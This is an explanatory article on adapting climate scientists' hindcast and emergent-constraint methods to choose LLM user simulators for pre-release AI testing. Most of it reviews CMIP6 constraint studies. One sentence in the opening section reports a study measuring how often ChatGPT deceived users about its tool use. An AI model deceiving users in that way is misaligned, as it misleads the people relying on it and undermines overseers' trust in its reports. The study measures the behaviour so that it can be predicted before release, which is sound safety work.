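# Using hindcast checks against observed trends to choose among simulated user populations for testing AI systems

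## What would a hindcast check on simulated users be?

In user simulation, one program plays the part of a person who is working with another program. The first program, the *user simulator*, is now usually a large language model. It converses with an AI assistant or agent, the *system under test*, so that developers can see how well or how safely that system performs before its public release. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, describe the goal as an agent that can reproduce each action a particular person might take on a particular task with a particular system. Testers usually need a *simulated user population*, which is a group of these simulated people with roughly the mix of traits and habits found among real users.

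The test result depends on which simulator plays the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o assist different simulated users with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when a second copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when the user was UserLM-8b, a small model the researchers had trained on real people's messages. Someone about to release a new assistant can easily get two scores like these and have little or no data from real users to show which is more accurate.

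In a *hindcast check* on simulated users, the tester would run each simulator over a past period in which real users' behaviour changed, compare the simulated change with the measured one, and put more trust in the simulators that came close. This would copy a method from climate science. Climate models give different amounts of future warming for the same emissions, and nobody can measure the future, so scientists often check which models reproduce the warming of past decades and rely more on those.

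### Some terms from forecasting

Suppose a café owner has a formula that predicts daily coffee sales from the weather, the time of year and the number of offices nearby. She runs a *hindcast* when she enters the conditions from the last three years and compares the output with her till receipts. She could also use the formula to estimate next year's sales, assuming that an office block opens across the road. That estimate is a *projection*, a forecast that applies only if the office block opens.

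Her sales rose over those three years from 200 cups a day to 260, and that rise of 60 is the *trend*. A formula can get the level of 260 right but miss the rise, for instance because she tuned it to last month's receipts. A railway station opened nearby during those years, and its passengers buy 45 of the extra cups. Those 45 cups are the *forced response*, the share of the change that an outside cause produced. The other 15 may be *internal variability*, fluctuations with no outside cause, as when a few regulars drift away or come back. If her brother and her accountant run their own formulas on the same question, the three formulas together make an *ensemble*.

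For an AI assistant, the outside cause might be the release of a new model, and the internal variability might be week-to-week changes in who uses the assistant and what they ask. These changes can be larger than the effect of the release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how often ChatGPT produced various kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving a user about its use of tools. The rates often changed more while one model was in use than when the next model replaced it. Some of that change had outside causes, since OpenAI also altered the assistant's standing instructions during those periods. A tester who compares one week before a release with one week after it may therefore be scoring simulators against changes that the release did not cause. Climate scientists reduce this problem by averaging over about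 30 years, according to researchers whom Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, interviewed in August 2026. ChatGPT has existed only since late 2022, so its data cannot yet be averaged over such a long period.

### Three ways to supply the users

The easiest way to simulate a user is to instruct a general-purpose language model to act as one. τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, does this. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the model playing the customer receives written instructions with that customer's objectives, and the agent has to get the necessary information through conversation. A *persona prompt* adds a description of the person. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as a set of attributes, such as demographic group, interests and style. The model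 bases each new message on these attributes and the conversation so far. To create a population, the tester writes many personas and sets their proportions. Personas can also be based on data, as in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, where Łajewska (2026) built them from anonymised records of months of user activity.

A model trained to be a helpful assistant tends to keep behaving like one when it plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) found that, on τ-bench, models prompted to act as users were too cooperative, gave complete information too readily at the start, and pushed back less than real people when the agent made a mistake.

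Fine-tuning on real user messages is meant to avoid this problem. Naous and colleagues took about 344,000 training conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o write a short, general summary of what each person wanted. They then trained a base model (a language model not yet trained to be an assistant) to write the person's next message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to produce an end marker where the person had stopped. The simulator learns the habits that people in the collection had when they wrote. This can help a hindcast, but a simulator trained on logs from the period being checked may do well simply because it was trained on the answers. The check is informative only when it is *out-of-sample*, meaning that its data played no part in building, tuning or choosing the simulator.

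The last option, replay, doesn't use an imitation user. Williams and colleagues take recorded conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. The user's words are real, but the user cannot react to the new reply.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which users' adaptation reverses a comparison between an old and a new assistant. Both write usable drafts for 90% of routine emails, but the new assistant's drafts are excellent far more often, and people who get an excellent draft come back with a harder request. On hard requests, the new assistant succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%. Yet over two rounds the new assistant has the lower success rate, 81.1% against 86.65%, because more of its users have moved on to hard requests. A live trial scored on raw success would therefore favour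 the old assistant, even though replaying one fixed set of messages to both would favour the new one.

Replayed users repeat what they did the first time, so nobody can use them to run a hindcast of user behaviour. Replay does allow a hindcast of the assistant, in which researchers feed last year's conversations to the next model and check whether the rate of some fault changes as it did in real use.

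### The procedure

With simulators that do react, the full check would go as follows.

1. Pick a measured trend. The tester needs a quantity that real logs record throughout a past period, for example the share of conversations in which the user corrects the assistant. Its change should stand well clear of internal variability, and the builders of the simulators should not have used it.
2. Run every candidate over that period. Each simulated population converses with the assistants that real users had at the time, the older model for the start of the period and its successor for the end.
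3. Score the match between the simulated and the measured change, allowing for noise in both. The minimum standard is the *persistence baseline*, the forecast that nothing will change. A simulator that misses the measured change by more than the whole of that change has done worse than this.
4. Drop the candidates that fit badly, or give them less weight, or use the pattern across all of them to adjust the forecast.
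5. Run the new system with whatever is left, and take the result as the forecast of its *deployed behaviour*, meaning what the system and its real users do together after release.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step. Users' behaviour depends partly on the assistant they are using, so a tester who no longer has the old models cannot run the check properly. The tester must also decide what information to supply by hand. Supplying a new model's release date seems fair, much as climate modellers supply the record of emissions. But specifying that people had by then learned to write longer requests supplies part of the result that the simulator ought to produce by itself. Balog and Zhai list adaptability among the properties of a good simulator, meaning that simulated users should learn from their interactions and revise their expectations. A simulator that starts every conversation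 afresh cannot generate a trend that comes from learning.

The fourth step covers three operations that can give different answers. In an invented example with three simulators, real users' corrections rose by 4 percentage points over the past period.

| Simulator | Simulated rise in corrections | Forecast failure rate of the new system |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 points | 10% |
| B | 12 points | 17% |
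| C | 1 point | 6% |

Without a check, the tester would average the three forecasts and get 11%. *Choosing* means keeping only the simulators whose rise is close enough to the measured one. If the cutoff is 2 points, only A remains and the forecast is 10%. *Weighting* keeps all three but counts them unequally. With weights of 0.6 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.3 for C, the forecast is 9.5%. *Adjusting* uses the relation between the columns. In each row the failure rate is five more than the rise, so a measured rise of 4 points corresponds to a failure rate of 9%, which none of the simulators produced.

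Choosing is easy to explain, but the cut-off is arbitrary and may leave only one simulator. Weighting needs a rule for converting a simulator's error into a weight. Adjusting makes the fullest use of the ensemble but requires the strongest assumption, that a relation found among simulators also holds for real people. With only three simulators, such a relation can appear by chance.

### Resemblance and predictivity

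The table is constructed so that simulators with a larger past rise also forecast more failures. If the last column were shuffled, the check would still pick A, because its past rise would still be the closest to the observed one, but it would be hard to say why A's forecast should be trusted more than the others. A simulator that gets one thing right may be good in general, but that is a guess that needs its own evidence.

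A tester wants to know a simulator's *predictivity*, which is how well results with the simulator forecast results with real users. A hindcast of user behaviour instead measures *resemblance*, which is how closely simulated users' words and actions match those of real users. It compares changes in behaviour rather than levels.

Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, separate the two formally. For training an assistant, they want the simulator whose way of picking the next action is most similar to that of real users. For evaluating one, they want

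|M(A, U) − M(A, U\*)| ≤ ε

where M is some measure of performance, A the assistant, U the real users, U\* the simulated ones, and ε the error that the tester can live with. Nothing in this condition mentions how the simulated users talk.

They also tested whether the simulator that most resembles the reference users also predicts their success rate most accurately. They set up five user populations that differed in patience and attitude, took each in turn as the reference, and ranked the other four as stand-ins for it. In six of ten comparisons, the ranking by resemblance and the ranking by accuracy of the success rate were negatively correlated. In one case, the simulator with the better resemblance on both of their measures was off by about 80 percentage points on the success rate, while a less similar one was off by about 20. This was a small exercise, and a formula with admittedly somewhat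 arbitrary weights decided which dialogues counted as successes. It shows that a simulator can resemble the reference users more closely than another does and still predict their success rate less accurately, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real people.

Zhou and colleagues compared simulated users with 451 real people, measuring behaviour and outcomes separately. For behaviour, they scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on four kinds of similarity to the human participants. For outcomes, they used a *calibration error*. They sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty, took the gap in each group between the agent's success rates with simulated and human users, and averaged the gaps, weighting each group by its number of tasks. GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-4o on behaviour, averaging about 72 over the four scores against about 66, but its calibration error was nearly twice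 as large, at 0.172 against 0.096. A tester who chose between the two on behaviour would therefore have picked the one that predicted the agent's success rate with real users less accurately.

The procedure needs a separate reason to believe that past fit predicts future accuracy. This could be an argument about mechanism, for example that users who correct the assistant more often expose more of its failures. It could also be a track record in which the simulators that fitted one period accurately forecast the next. Even a good record can become unreliable when the public changes, which is presumably why *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a methodological guide, advises researchers in sensitive domains to collect current human data and verify that the historical patterns still hold.

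### Work on the separate parts

No published study seems to have put user simulators through all five steps. The hindcast check is for now an analogy, and researchers have worked on its parts separately. *Sim4IA-Bench* (Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025) withholds the last query of real academic search sessions and has each simulator propose ten candidates for it. This tests prediction of the next action within a session and involves no trend. The paper also notes that there is little shared understanding of what makes a simulator good. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) examines the full distribution of behaviour in a population. Łajewska tests predictivity directly, using simulated users to forecast which of two product variants real users will prefer.

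The nearest thing to a hindcast is in Kang's (2026) Berkeley dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models*. Kang gave language models long invented life stories, set the year by adding an interview answer that stated it, and had the simulated people play the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another. Kang measured how much more players gave to a member of their own political party than to a member of the rival one. In human studies, this gap was 0.68 in 2014 data and 2.40 in 2019 data. The simulated gaps were 0.72 and 2.38.

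This matches the measured change very closely. But the two human studies also differed in the wording of their instructions and in how they recruited people, and Kang could vary each of these separately in the simulation. Changing the wording raised the simulated gap by 1.18 on average, while changing the year raised it by 0.40, so most of the simulated rise had little to do with the passage of time. The simulated people also stood in for participants in experiments and had no assistant to talk to, and Kang did not use the fit to pick a simulator for a later forecast.

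## How do climate scientists use an observed trend to choose among models?

By early 2020, research centres had submitted 29 models to the sixth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), in which each centre runs its own climate model on the same scenarios. *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* (Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues, 2020) reported that ten of the 29 had a climate sensitivity above the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had judged likely in its previous report.

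*Equilibrium climate sensitivity* (ECS) is the warming that would follow a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air, once temperatures had stopped rising. Running a large model to that point would take too long, so modellers usually quadruple the carbon dioxide, simulate 150 years, extrapolate the warming to the point where the planet would stop gaining heat, and halve the result. To measure the *transient climate response* (TCR), they raise carbon dioxide by 1% a year and record the warming when it has doubled, after about 70 years. TCR is smaller than ECS because the ocean is still taking up heat at that point. TCR is the better guide to warming within a century.

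Some of the new models gave 2.5 to 3°C of warming in scenarios meant to keep it well below 2°C. Governments would have to cut emissions faster than planned if these models were right, but if they were wrong, the plain average of the CMIP6 models was too high. Nobody had picked the 29 models to represent the range of plausible climates, so the number of high ones was weak evidence of how likely high warming was.

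### Why past and future warming go together

Tokarska and colleagues wanted a measured quantity that could separate the believable models from the others, and they started from a physical argument. Greenhouse gases add heat to the planet, and to a first approximation the warming is proportional to the added heat. The amount of warming per unit of heat depends on feedbacks. Melting ice, for example, exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. A model with strong feedbacks will warm a lot as carbon dioxide rises, in the simulated 1990s as well as the simulated 2090s. So models that warmed too fast in the past should also warm too fast in the future. Climate scientists use the term *emergent constraint* for a relation like this, which appears across an ensemble and lets them narrow a forecast with a past measurement.

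The argument works only if greenhouse gases caused most of the past warming. Tokarska and colleagues therefore set three criteria for the period:

1. It is long enough for internal variability to matter little.
2. The slow natural swings of the Pacific and Atlantic oceans show little trend over the period, or cancel out, so that the observed warming is close to the forced response.
3. Other outside influences stay roughly constant. The main one is aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, which cool the planet. They may cool it throughout the period, provided the amount of cooling hardly changes.

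The full record since 1850 meets the first two criteria but fails the third. Models differ widely on how much aerosols cooled the planet over that time, so a model with too much greenhouse warming can match the record if it also has too much aerosol cooling. After about 1980 the aerosol effect levelled off. Between 1981 and 2017 the world warmed by about 0.19°C per decade. The researchers estimated that the Pacific had lowered this rate by 0.02°C and the Atlantic had raised it by 0.01°C. In the models, changing aerosols lowered it by another 0.01°C over nearly the same years. Random fluctuations could shift a trend of this length by about 0.035°C per decade in either direction.

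They also had to make the observed and simulated trends comparable. Over the oceans, temperature records use water temperature, whereas the simulated trends use air temperature, which has risen slightly faster. The researchers added 0.014°C per decade to the observed trend to correct for this.

Across the CMIP6 models, the simulated trend for 1981–2017 had a correlation of 0.82 with TCR, where 1 would mean that all the models lay exactly on a rising line. The researchers drew the best-fitting line through the models and estimated the real-world TCR by reading off the value that corresponded to the observed trend. This is the adjusting described in the previous section. No model is dropped, and even the worst-fitting ones help determine the slope of the line.

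For their main estimate of TCR, they used 1981–2014 instead, because the standard historical runs end in 2014 and more models had data for that period. The correlation was a little lower, at 0.74. The models' median TCR was 1.95°C, and the line gave 1.60°C. The two-thirds probability range moved from 1.55–2.55°C to 1.20–1.99°C.

Extending the window to 2017 raises the median from 1.60°C to 1.71°C, partly because a cool phase in the Pacific held back warming more in the shorter period and partly because fewer models had the extra years. The method of fitting the line matters about as much. A method that allows for noise in the models' own trends gives 1.45°C, and one that uses every run gives 1.71°C. All these figures are well below 1.95°C, so the direction of the correction looks solid, but its size varies by about a quarter of a degree between defensible choices.

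A correlation among a few dozen models can also be a coincidence. To check, the researchers removed the global average from each model's map of warming, which left only the pattern of places that warmed faster or slower than the rest, such as the Arctic and the continents. The strength of this pattern correlated with TCR at 0.71 among CMIP6 models, and models with a very high TCR showed a stronger pattern than observed. The correlation between the global trend and TCR also remained when they added models from the previous round, CMIP5. Both results support the view that feedbacks produce the correlation.

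The recent warming trend was less closely linked to ECS than to TCR. TCR depends partly on how fast the ocean takes up heat, so it does not rise in proportion to ECS, and feedbacks may change in future as the pattern of warming changes. Of the ten models with an ECS above 4.5°C, seven had a recent trend outside the observed range, even after allowing two standard deviations for uncertainty, and three had a trend within it. Tokarska and colleagues concluded that an ECS this high was unlikely, though not strictly ruled out.

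### Conditioning the forecast on the past

*Making climate projections conditional on historical observations* (Ribes, Qasmi and Gillett, 2021) uses the same link between past and future, but with the whole temperature record instead of a single trend. Its method is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a provisional forecast and revises it using evidence.

They first estimated the forced response of 22 CMIP6 models for every year from 1850 to 2100. The average of the 22 served as the provisional forecast. The differences between models showed how uncertain each year was and how strongly the past years varied together with the future ones. They then brought in the measured temperatures for 1850 to 2019 through the equation

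y = Hx + ε

where x is the real forced response in all 251 years, H picks out the 170 years that people have already measured, y is the measured temperatures, and ε is noise from measurement errors and internal variability. Standard formulas for normal distributions then give the revised forecast of x, including the part that still lies in the future.

With one past quantity and one future quantity, the revision reduces to a single line:

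new forecast = ensemble mean + [covariance of past and future ÷ (model variance + observation noise)] × (observed − simulated past)

The *covariance* measures how much the past and future values rise and fall together across the models. It equals their correlation multiplied by the spreads of both. The model variance is the square of the models' spread in the past quantity, and the observation noise is also squared.

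Suppose a set of climate models has an average past trend of 0.25°C per decade, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.05, and average future warming of 4.0°C, with a spread of 0.8. Across the models, the correlation between past trend and future warming is 0.8. The observed trend is 0.19°C per decade, with noise of 0.03.

- The covariance is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.032.
- The model variance plus the noise is 0.05² + 0.03² = 0.0034.
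- Dividing the first by the second gives about 9.4, so each 0.01°C per decade of mismatch moves the forecast by about 0.094°C.
- The observed trend is 0.06 below the simulated one, so the forecast falls by about 0.56°C, from 4.0°C to 3.44°C.

The uncertainty also falls, from a spread of 0.8°C to about 0.58°C. The new variance is the old variance minus the squared covariance divided by the same 0.0034, or 0.64 − 0.30 = 0.34, and the new spread is its square root.

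The formula adjusts the forecast less when the measured trend is noisier. With no noise, the forecast would drop further, to 3.23°C. With noise of 0.10 instead of 0.03, it would fall only to 3.85°C, because a mismatch of 0.06 could then easily be chance.

The covariance matters even more, because when it is zero, the observed trend does not change the forecast at all, as Li, Zwiers and Zhang (2025) point out in *Should we think of observationally constrained multidecade climate projections as predictions?* Even if the models overstated the past trend by a factor of three, the best estimate of the future would still be their plain average, because in that ensemble a model's error about the past carries no information about its projection of the future.

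A weakness of the formula is that it calculates the new spread without using the observed trend. In the example, the spread would shrink to 0.58°C even if the real trend lay far outside anything the models had produced, which ought to make a forecaster less confident. The formula assumes, as Ribes and colleagues state openly, that the real climate behaves like one more draw from the same population as the models. Tokarska and colleagues also warn that their own range may be too narrow if all the models lack some process that operates in reality.

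The full method lowered the TCR estimate from 1.98 ± 0.74°C to 1.84 ± 0.51°C (90% ranges). Tokarska and colleagues found a larger drop. The two results differ most at the low end, where the 90% range starts at 0.90°C in Tokarska and colleagues' study and at 1.33°C in Ribes and colleagues'. Ribes and colleagues suggest that their longer record may explain this difference, because it includes the total warming to date. They estimate forced warming by 2020 at about 1.2°C, and no CMIP6 model has a TCR below its own forced warming in 2020. A real TCR of 0.9°C would therefore be hard to reconcile with the models' behavior.

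Ribes and colleagues could use the years before 1980, which Tokarska and colleagues had avoided, because they compared the shape of the whole curve. Greenhouse gas and aerosol emissions rose and levelled off at different times, so a year-by-year record helps separate their effects in a way that a single trend from 1850 to today would not.

### Weighting the models

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, gave unequal weights to 33 CMIP6 models. The weight of model i is

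wᵢ = exp[−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²] ÷ (1 + Σ exp[−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²])

where the sum runs over all the other models j. The top half rewards performance. Dᵢ is the distance between the model and the observations, and σ_D sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. A model at a distance of half σ_D scores 0.78, one at σ_D scores 0.37, and one at twice σ_D scores only 0.02. A small σ_D therefore gives nearly all the weight to a few models, while a large one treats them almost equally. The researchers chose its value with tests in which one model plays the part of reality, a technique that the next section describes.

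The denominator of the formula reduces the weight of models that closely resemble others. Research centres share ideas, code and whole components, so two entries in the ensemble may be nearly the same model. Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j, measured on maps of average temperature and air pressure. If model j is an exact duplicate of model i, Sᵢⱼ is zero, the denominator becomes 2, and each model gets half the weight it would have had alone. A model unlike any other keeps its full weight. The share given to MIROC6, a Japanese model similar to few others, more than doubled this way.

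The distance Dᵢ combines five comparisons for 1980–2014. The map of warming trends counts for half. The other half consists of the geographical pattern of temperature, its year-to-year variability, and the same two measures for air pressure at sea level. Brunner and colleagues ignored errors in the global average temperature, such as a model being uniformly one degree too warm, because these errors have no correlation with projected warming.

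The researchers considered using the trend alone, since it had the highest correlation with future warming of all the measures they examined. But it was also the noisiest. Modelling centres often run the same model several times from slightly different starting conditions, and the trends from these repeated runs differed about as much as the trends from different models. A weight based only on the trend would therefore depend partly on which run the researchers used. A model might also match the trend by luck while getting much else wrong, and the other four measures make such a model less likely to receive a large weight.

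The best-performing model, GFDL-ESM4, received about four times an equal share of the weight, while the three worst each received less than a twentieth of an equal share. Every model with a TCR above 2.5°C received less than an equal share, but the most heavily weighted models had middling TCRs, between 1.5 and 2.5°C, rather than the lowest.

### How the IPCC combined the methods

The IPCC's 2021 report was the first in which the panel built observations of past warming explicitly into its temperature projections. In the chapter *Future Global Climate*, Lee, Marotzke and colleagues (2021) averaged the trend-based estimates by Tokarska and colleagues, Ribes and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues. Liang and colleagues had used a version of the weighting formula with the temperature trend as the only measure. The average of the three estimates made up half of the final figure. The other half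 came from an emulator, a very simple climate model, which Lee, Marotzke and colleagues had set to match the IPCC's own ranges for ECS and TCR. Those ranges also drew on ancient climates and on studies of individual physical processes.

The table gives the central estimates of warming around the end of the century in a scenario with very high emissions.

| Source | Way of using observations | Period and baseline | Plain CMIP6 models | With observations |
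|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokarska and colleagues | Line through the models, trend for 1981–2017 | 2081–2100, against 1850–1900 | 4.69°C | 4.15°C |
| Ribes and colleagues | Conditioning on 1850–2019 | 2100, against 1850–1900 | 5.4°C | 4.9°C |
| Brunner and colleagues | Weighting on five measures | 2081–2100, against 1995–2014 | 4.1°C | 3.7°C |
| Lee and colleagues | Three estimates plus emulator | 2081–2100, against 1995–2014 | 4.0°C | 3.5°C |

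The rows use different baselines, so only the change within each row is comparable. Each method lowers the forecast by roughly a tenth, which shows that the correction does not depend on one statistical technique. The agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because all four methods use the CMIP6 models and much the same temperature history, and the last row partly consists of the first two.

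The chapter is generally cautious about this practice. Lee and colleagues found no universal, robust method for weighting an ensemble and said that expert judgement had to play a part. They noted that the previous IPCC report had selected models for its forecast of Arctic sea ice by their past performance, and that later work showed internal variability had contaminated the selection. For many quantities that do not rise in step with global temperature, such as rainfall over land, they saw no robust evidence for narrowing the range and kept the unadjusted ensemble.

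### Screening out the hot models

The IPCC's procedure yields a global average temperature and little else. Someone who studies floods in one region needs daily rainfall from actual model runs. In *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues therefore proposed a shortcut that anyone can apply. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), the team's own account of the proposal, gives the rule: keep the models whose TCR lies between 1.4 and 2.2°C, the range that the IPCC had judged likely, and average those equally. In symbols,

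forecast = average of Fᵢ over all models with 1.4 ≤ TCRᵢ ≤ 2.2

where Fᵢ is the forecast of model i. This removes 40% of the CMIP6 models and comes very close to the IPCC's projections of global temperature. A similar screen on ECS, from 2.5 to 4°C, also works but removes 60%.

This rule uses the observed trend only indirectly. The IPCC used the measured warming, along with other evidence, to set its range for TCR, and the screen tests each model against that range rather than against the temperature record. A model could therefore reproduce the trend well and still fail. The cut-off is also abrupt, since a model with a TCR of 2.19°C counts in full while one with 2.21°C is excluded.

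Hausfather and colleagues did not want to discard the hot models. Carbon Brief recommends them for studying unlikely but very damaging outcomes, and warns that screening models may lose good information about other things. For example, the risk of future drought in the North American southwest is highly uncertain but has little to do with a model's climate sensitivity. For such questions, the team suggests comparing the models at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of the year each one reaches it. All the models can then be used, because a hot model only reaches 2°C sooner.

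Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) opposed the proposal in the same journal. In *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*, they argued against giving these models less weight in studies of climate impacts. According to the IPCC chapter, warming above its assessed range is very unlikely but cannot be excluded.

Newer data have made the case against the hot models less clear. In *Comparing climate models with observations* (Skeptical Science, December 2025), Hausfather finds that the CMIP6 average has warmed about 25% faster than the real world since 1970, while the screened set has warmed at about the observed rate. But over the last two decades, the full CMIP6 set matches observations better. The world warmed by about 0.4°C per decade over the most recent 15 years, roughly twice the rate that Tokarska and colleagues used.

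Fifteen years is a short period by their first criterion. The period began with a strong La Niña, a natural cooling of the tropical Pacific, and an El Niño, the corresponding warming, came near its end, so part of the steep rise is probably internal variability. Hausfather cites an estimate that people have caused about 0.27°C of warming per decade, which would favour the screened models. He expects it will take a few more years of measurements to settle how much of the recent rate of warming will last.

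## How well does that choice predict warming that was not used to make it?

The corrected forecasts by Tokarska and colleagues, Ribes and colleagues and the IPCC concern the end of this century, so nobody can compare them with measurements for decades. Ten years of measurements would be a weak test, because internal variability can hide or exaggerate the forced warming over so short a time. Climate scientists therefore test their methods on simulated climates, where they already know the later warming.

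### Letting a model play the part of reality

In a *pseudo-observation test*, also known as an imperfect model test, one run of a climate model stands in for the real world.

1. Pick a run that covers both past and future, and treat its temperatures up to today as if thermometers had recorded them.
2. Take the model that produced this run out of the ensemble, so that the right answer is not among the candidates.
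3. Choose, weight or adjust the remaining models, using only the past of the run.
4. Compare the resulting forecast with the run's own future.
5. Repeat with other runs, including some from models that warm a lot and some from models that warm little.

Suppose the remaining models average a past trend of 0.25°C per decade and future warming of 4.0°C, as in the earlier example of the conditioning formula, where each 0.01°C per decade of mismatch moves the forecast by about 0.094°C. The run treated as reality has a past trend of 0.31°C per decade, so the forecast rises to about 4.56°C. The researcher then checks the run's future warming, which is 4.9°C. The plain average missed by 0.9°C and the corrected forecast by 0.34°C. The corrected 5–95% range, roughly 3.6 to 5.5°C, contains the outcome.

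One success could be luck, so researchers measure the average error over many runs and how often the stated range contains the outcome. A 5–95% range should contain it 90% of the time. If a method narrows the range but the outcome falls inside it only 70% of the time, the method's users will be overconfident.

### Weighting models by their trend

Liang, Gillett and Monahan (2020), in *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming Constrained Using the Observed Warming Trend*, ran this test on their trend-only weighting, which uses 1970–2014. Liang's (2023) dissertation, *Constraining Climate Model Projections of 21st-Century Global and Regional Warming*, includes the study and gives the details. The researchers drew one run at random from each of about 30 models and treated each run in turn as if it were the real climate. They repeated this for 5,000 random draws.

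In a scenario with very high emissions, weighting reduced the typical error by 0.04°C for 2041–2060 and by 0.12°C for 2081–2100. It also narrowed the 5–95% range by about a quarter. Roughly a fifth of the outcomes still fell in each fifth of the forecast distribution, so the narrower range was not overconfident.

The weighted forecasts matched the simulated realities far better in the past than in the future. The correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.97 for the 1970–2014 trend but 0.42 for warming in 2081–2100. The first figure is so high because the researchers had used that trend to weight the models. Only the second measures how well the method predicts data that were not used in the weighting, so judging the method by its fit to the past would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

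The unweighted average has a correlation close to −1 in this test, but this is an artefact because removing a hot model from the ensemble makes the average cooler, and vice versa. Weighting reduces the error modestly, which is a fairer measure of what it adds.

With the real trend, the weights lowered the average forecast for 2081–2100 only slightly, from 3.90 to 3.82°C above the 1995–2014 level. They lowered the top of the 5–95% range much more, from 5.34 to 4.77°C.

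### Testing the method on cool and hot climates

Li, Zwiers and Zhang tested the conditioning method of Ribes and colleagues, which uses the temperature of every year instead of a single trend. In place of the real climate, they used simulations from three models that research centres had run 40 or 50 times each.

| Model playing reality | Runs | ECS | TCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIROC6 | 50 | 2.61°C | 1.55°C |
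| ACCESS-ESM1.5 | 40 | 3.87°C | 1.95°C |
| CanESM5 | 50 | 5.62°C | 2.74°C |

MIROC6 warms much less than the average of the other models, ACCESS-ESM1.5 about as much, and CanESM5 much more. A method that lowered every forecast would do well on MIROC6 and badly on CanESM5. For each run, the researchers forecast the warming between 1994–2023 and 2074–2093, a lead time of 50 years.

Using only the years 1851–1900 gave forecasts as wrong and as uncertain as the plain average, because greenhouse gases had not yet caused detectable warming that could show how sensitive each climate was. Every period that ran up to 2023, even one starting in 1981, removed most of the error in the average forecast for both the hot and the cool model.

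Longer records narrowed the range further. With CanESM5 treated as reality and very high emissions, data for 1851–2023 narrowed the 5–95% range by about 55% (1.48°C), compared with 36% (0.99°C) for 1981–2023. With low emissions, the shorter record narrowed the range somewhat more, by 43%. In the high-emission tests, 92% of the outcomes fell inside the 5–95% range, close to the intended 90%.

A straight-line trend helped less than the year-by-year series for the same period. A trend leaves out how much the world had already warmed before the period began. When Li, Zwiers and Zhang added the starting level of the line, the results came closer to those from the full series. Among simple trends, those starting between 1931 and 1961 worked best. Internal variability can easily distort the shorter trends that start later, and trends that start earlier fit a straight line to warming that followed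 a curve.

Better climate models would not remove all of the remaining error, because there is only one observed history and chance affects it. Among the CanESM5 runs, the method predicted a warmer future for those with a faster past trend, but they turned out no warmer than the others. The differences in trend came from internal variability, and the method treated them as differences in sensitivity. This alone could make the best estimates for runs of a single model differ by more than 1°C.

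The researchers also cut off the record at the dates of successive IPCC reports to see when the method would have started to work. It had some skill by the 1990s, but clear skill for all three models only from about 2000. When ACCESS-ESM1.5 is treated as reality under very high emissions, the typical error falls as the record lengthens, to around 0.15°C for predictions 20 years ahead and 0.3°C for 50 years ahead.

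Li, Zwiers and Zhang conclude that forecasts this good deserve to be called predictions, although they still depend on which emissions path the world follows. For the real climate under very high emissions, they predict 3.3°C of further warming by 2074–2093, with a 90% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C.

### Which past measurements help

The warming trend is only one of many things a model can get right about the past. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2023) compared it with some others in *What aspect of model performance is the most relevant to skillful future projection*, a preprint on summer temperatures in China. They used simulations from CanESM5, MIROC6 and EC-Earth3 (which has middling sensitivity) in place of real observations. They weighted the other models by how well those models reproduced the simulated climate of 1971–2014, and then forecast 2041–2060.

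Weighting the models by how well they matched the trend for China as a whole improved the forecasts. When CanESM5 stood in for reality, the unweighted models underestimated the warming by 1.29°C and the weighted ones by about 0.8°C. Weighting by average temperatures brought no improvement, because how hot a model's summers are today has little to do with how much they will warm. Combining the two measures equally worked better than using average temperatures alone but worse than using the trend alone.

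Brunner and colleagues gave the trend only half of their score because it is noisy, but including measures unrelated to future warming reduces the influence of the trend, which is related to it. Averaging each model's runs before calculating its trend, as Li, Zhang and Jiang did, reduces the noise without reducing the trend's influence, at least for models with several runs.

The size of the area also mattered. Trends at single grid points, about 2.5 degrees apart, were hardly any use because internal variability is large at that scale. Using the global trend improved the forecast for China as a whole, but the effect varied by location and sometimes made the local forecast worse.

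In one case, with EC-Earth3 treated as reality, weighting by average climate narrowed the forecast range more than weighting by the trend did, but its forecast distribution matched the actual outcomes less well. A tester who chose the method with the narrowest range would have picked the wrong one.

### A test against measured temperatures

A pseudo-observation test uses a climate model's output in place of real observations, which may make the task easier than forecasting the real climate. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, used measured temperatures instead. They ranked 17 models by their error over 20 years, for example 1900–1919, averaged the best ones, and compared that average with the temperatures measured over the next 20 years. They then repeated this, moving both periods forward a year at a time, up to 1999. They also tried periods of 10 and 30 years and every group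 size from 1 to 16 models.

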